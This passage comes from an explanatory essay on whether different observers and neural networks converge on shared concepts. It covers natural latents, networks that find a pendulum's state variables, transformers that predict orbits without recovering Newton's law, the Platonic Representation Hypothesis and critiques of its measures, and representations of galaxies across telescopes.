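Even when Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, there may be no practical way to calculate hers from his. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave the example of a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The coded message has as much mutual information with the original as the original has with itself, but someone who has only the coded version can't read it. Wentworth accepted this criticism. The theorem therefore doesn't remove the dependence on computing power, because two observers can have the same information in forms that neither can translate.

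Bob may also have no use for Alice's concept. If his latent is the complete state of one region of the gas, it determines the temperature, but he may never calculate the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that can carry only limited information from one part of the data to another to use natural latents, because no smaller quantity contains all the information that one part provides about the other. They don't claim to have proved this, and it applies only to systems whose goals give them a reason to predict one part from the other.

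They also point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies can already pick out most of the likely meanings. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but they may share them because they have similar senses and brains. Soares guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would largely determine which of them it used.

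## Learning systems trained apart

Researchers can test Soares's guess on artificial neural networks, because they can train several of them on the same physical system, change one thing at a time and compare what the networks have learned.

### Counting the variables of a pendulum

A *double pendulum* is one rod hanging from the end of another. Physicists describe its motion with four variables, the angle of each rod and how fast each angle is changing. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Boyuan Chen and colleagues tested whether a neural network would find these variables from video, without any information about the physics. They used videos of nine systems.

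The network compresses two consecutive frames into a list of numbers and uses the list to predict the next frames. It needs two frames because one would show where the rods are but not how fast they are moving. The researchers then estimate how many independent ways the list can vary. This number can be smaller than the length of the list, just as an ant on a curled sheet of paper can move in only two independent directions, even though it takes three numbers to give its position in the room. A second network compresses the list to the estimated number of variables.

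Columbia Engineering (2022), the school where the team did most of the work, reports an estimate of 4.7 variables for the double pendulum, which has four, and 2.05 for a single pendulum, which has two. It says that all the estimates for known systems were within one of the true number. An error of this size matters, because rounding 4.7 would give five variables, and the researchers could recognise the error only because they already knew the answer. They had no such check for a lava lamp (8 variables), a fire (24) or the inflatable figure that waves outside a car showroom (8).

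Two of the four variables that the network found for the double pendulum roughly matched the angles of the rods. The network's predictions were good, but Chen's team found no good match for the other two variables among velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities. Each time the researchers restarted the training, the network found the same number of variables, but the variables were different. Hod Lipson, who led the laboratory, had wondered whether aliens would discover the same laws of physics as people. The team took the result to mean that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

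### The same information in different coordinates

How much these descriptions really differ depends on whether each can be translated into the others. Suppose a single pendulum is at 10 degrees and moving at 4 degrees per second. One network might store the numbers 10 and 4, and another might store their sum and difference, 14 and 6. (Adding an angle to a speed makes no physical sense, but a network handles both as plain numbers.) Half of 14 + 6 is 10 and half of 14 − 6 is 4, so anyone with one pair can work out the other, which means the two networks store the same information in different coordinates.

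In the terms used for the gas, both networks sort the pendulum's possible motions into the same macrostates but label them differently. The alien physicist who tracked energy and never defined pressure differed from human physicists in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also guarantees agreement only on information, because it shows that one observer's latent variable is a function of the other's. The restarted networks probably agree on information too, since they all predicted well with the same number of variables. That isn't proof, because two sets of four variables could omit different details that hardly affect the next frame.

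Even the number of variables is fixed only if similar motions must have similar descriptions. Otherwise, someone could store the numbers 0.12 and 0.34 as the single number 0.1324 by alternating their digits, although a tiny movement of the pendulum could then make that number jump. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that without such a constraint the networks' variables were highly disorganised, and that requiring smoothness made them orderly. Smoothness still gives no reason to prefer 10 and 4 to 14 and 6, because both pairs change smoothly as the pendulum swings.

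### Orbits without a force law

Coordinates matter more when a learner has to use what it knows for a new purpose. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also explained many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation.

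A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next position in ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had a sun and up to ten planets, with positions recorded every week or every six months. On solar systems it had not seen, the transformer's $R^2$ was above 0.9999. This score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, so the typical error was less than 1% of the spread in positions.

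The researchers then trained the network a little further, this time to give the force on a planet. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and its answers for the other points were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

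where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. When the researchers gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

Missing information about the planets' masses doesn't fully explain this failure. Nobody could calculate the force on a planet from the simulated positions alone, because they reveal almost nothing about its mass. A light planet's path doesn't depend on its own mass, since doubling the mass doubles both the force on the planet and its resistance to being moved, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. But for our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which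 removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion around their common centre does reveal both masses. The formula for that network was $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which is still wrong.

For their main test, they invented 100 small tasks that didn't involve forces. The answer to each task depended in a simple way on the true masses, relative positions and velocities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each task and compared that copy's answers for different new orbits. A network that organised orbits by these quantities would tend to give similar answers for similar states, but this one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. It must have had most of the information that determines a planet's next position, since it predicted that position so well, but the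 information was not in a form that made it easy to learn to answer Newtonian questions.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn in place of the underlying state. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the next move from the list of moves so far, and about 90% of the networks' top choices were legal. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The networks also treated two different boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both. Training to predict the next move seems to have shaped which boards the networks grouped together, much as the scoring rule determined the groupings in Harwood's pixel game.

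These networks had one narrow task each, so they are weak evidence against the argument from general goals. They do show that a network can accurately predict a system governed by Newton's law without forming Newton's concepts. A learner's *inductive bias*, the kind of solution it favours before seeing any data, also matters. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work by Lemos and others, in which a network recovered the law of gravitation from orbits after researchers built Newton's laws of motion into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also uses inductive biases to explain why the force failed to emerge. Physicists have such a bias too, since they expect one short law to hold in every solar system.

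### Pictures and their captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This is the best-known claim that learning systems converge. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

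A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers that it computes from it. Comparing two networks' lists number by number would test whether they agree on coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network placed close together. Let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ items that network A places nearest to item $i$, and $N_B(i)$ the same for network B. For $n$ items, the score is the average overlap:

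$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)\big| .$$

They first compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places, with $k$ equal to 10. Networks that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another more than weaker networks did. They then gave vision networks 1,024 images from Wikipedia, gave language networks the captions, and compared the two kinds of network. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks.

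The highest score was about 0.16, while two unrelated networks would score about $k/(n-1)$, or 0.01. A typical image and its caption therefore shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. This is still far from complete agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

They suggest that capable networks converge because few representations serve many tasks at once, because larger networks are better at finding the best solution, and because networks favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world where every sensor records each event without losing anything. One common training method teaches a network to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't. Under certain conditions, its best solution makes the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ equal to

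$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant. If red and orange occur side by side four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is $\log 4$ plus that constant. A network trained on any other complete record of the same events would find the same relation, even if the record contained no colours.

Real sensors lose information. Huh and colleagues point out that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and they found that shorter, less detailed captions matched images less well. Their proof assumes that observers receive the same information in different forms, so it has a similar limitation to the theorem about Alice and Bob.

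### What the similarity scores measure

Whether networks seem to converge depends heavily on the measure. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the similarities that two networks assign to every pair of items, including items that are far apart. Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA and thought it might be too strict, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is weaker because the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

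Larger networks can also look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons, width and depth. Width is how many numbers each representation contains. For two sets of independent random numbers, CKA averages about $d/(n+d)$, where $d$ is the width and $n$ is the number of items. In the paper's comparisons $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8, so pure noise would score from 0.16 to 0.89. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a good match by luck.

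To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, repeated the whole comparison, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The table gives the correlation between a language network's ability and its similarity to vision networks:

| Measure | Before the correction | After the correction |
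|---|---|---|
| CKA, which uses all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which fits one whole set of points onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The networks increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes the same distinction between relations and distances, both locally and across the whole data set, and its subtitle, *Structure over Geometry*, favours relations. Agreement on distances is the stronger criterion, because two networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbour, but not the reverse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders the various criteria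 by strength in this way.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the nearest-neighbour comparison with about a million candidate neighbours instead of 1,024, and found a weaker link between alignment and language ability. One possible reason is that the larger set tests finer distinctions. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a terrier may be other kinds of dog, while a large one has enough terriers for two networks to disagree about which are most alike.

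*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that no measure based on correlation can establish what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. In the original maze, a signal in a mouse's brain that matched the side with the cheese could represent the cheese, the smell, or either one. Even a perfect match between two mice's signals would not settle the question. That would take a test like the crossed corridors.

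### Human data at human scales

The remaining agreement may come from the networks' shared data and design, which is a simpler explanation than the structure of reality. People took the photographs, mostly of things they could see and thought worth recording, and wrote the captions in languages that have words for those things. Engineers then trained the networks using a few related designs and methods. Two students who learned from the same textbook will agree whether or not the book is right, and networks trained on human records could agree for the same reason. If so, their agreement is weak evidence about observers in general.

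Huh and colleagues accept part of this. They note that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that the available hardware suits some designs better than others, so networks could converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their claim to systems that perform many tasks, because a system built for one purpose may do better with a shortcut. Their result about captions fits both explanations, since a longer caption contains more information about the scene and more human judgement about what matters in it.

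A defender can answer that convergence should appear once networks learn from everything, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. People also chose those instruments and subjects, so even a larger collection would reflect human choices. The readings still wouldn't be arbitrary, because a person who builds a thermometer doesn't decide what temperature it will show. Researchers have also reported similar alignment among networks that model chemical notation and among networks that model the forces between atoms. These subjects are far from human scales, although the networks may still share data or methods.

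A better test would give learners different sensors, scales and tasks, but the same physical system. For a box of argon, one network could learn from a pressure gauge, another from light scattered by the gas and a third from the paths of individual atoms. Each would predict something different, and none would be trained on photographs or text. If physics makes observers agree, researchers should be able to recover the temperature from all three networks, whereas the shared-data explanation gives no reason to expect this.

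Changing the physics would make the test stronger. For example, networks trained on the rubidium gas in narrow tubes should all need extra variables. If the networks' variables stayed the same when the conservation laws changed, their agreement would have to come from their design.

### One galaxy through two instruments

Astronomy comes closest to this test. Different telescopes observe the same galaxies at different wavelengths and resolutions, and physicists can reconcile the results. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) argues that this success makes astrophysics an external standard for judging whether neural networks are converging on the physics.

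In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) applied 36 pretrained networks to galaxies observed by more than one instrument. They matched images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii with images from other surveys, including infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and with spectra, which show how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. When they compared two sets of images, they used the same network for both, which makes agreement easier to achieve than it would be for networks trained separately on each telescope's data.

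All 139 comparisons showed more agreement about neighbours than chance would produce, after a correction for searching through many layers. Unlike in Huh's study, agreement did not increase with network size. Most of the agreement remained after the effects of brightness, colour and redshift (the stretching of a galaxy's light, which astronomers use to estimate its distance) were removed. Most of what the representations share is therefore something else, which could be as simple as the galaxy's shape or its orientation in the picture.

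Duraphe and colleagues then tested whether the agreement was useful for physics. They fitted a linear formula that predicts redshift from a network's representation of one survey's images, and applied it unchanged to the same network's representation of the other survey's images. Within a single survey, the average $R^2$ was 0.50. Between the Subaru images and a Webb survey called COSMOS-Web, $R^2$ was negative for every network, with a median of −1.43. At that median, the squared errors were about 2.4 times as large as those from guessing the average redshift for every galaxy.

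The representations differ in their coordinates more than in their information. The formulas worked within each survey, so the representations contained information about redshift, but in forms that a single formula could not use. Applying one instrument's formula directly to the other's data would give nonsense, however well the neighbours matched. A translation between the two representations might still exist. In a separate comparison of images and spectra, the researchers learned a transformation that made it easier to match the two records of the same galaxy, but they did not test whether a formula for redshift would then carry over.

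Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, started from the idea that each network gives a noisy view of a common structure. They combined the representations of galaxy images from 22 networks in eight families, and the combination beat each individual network on 19 of 21 measures of how well it predicted galaxies' physical properties and shapes. Its performance also transferred across surveys, so the failure that Duraphe and colleagues found in single networks may not apply to a combination. Performance improved as they added networks, especially ones with different designs. If the networks had converged on the same representation, adding more would not have helped. The gain could come from averaging out each network's errors, as Smith and Sourav's idea suggests, or from combining facts that different networks had captured, as happened when a third person heard both Jones's and Brown's predictions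 about Ella.
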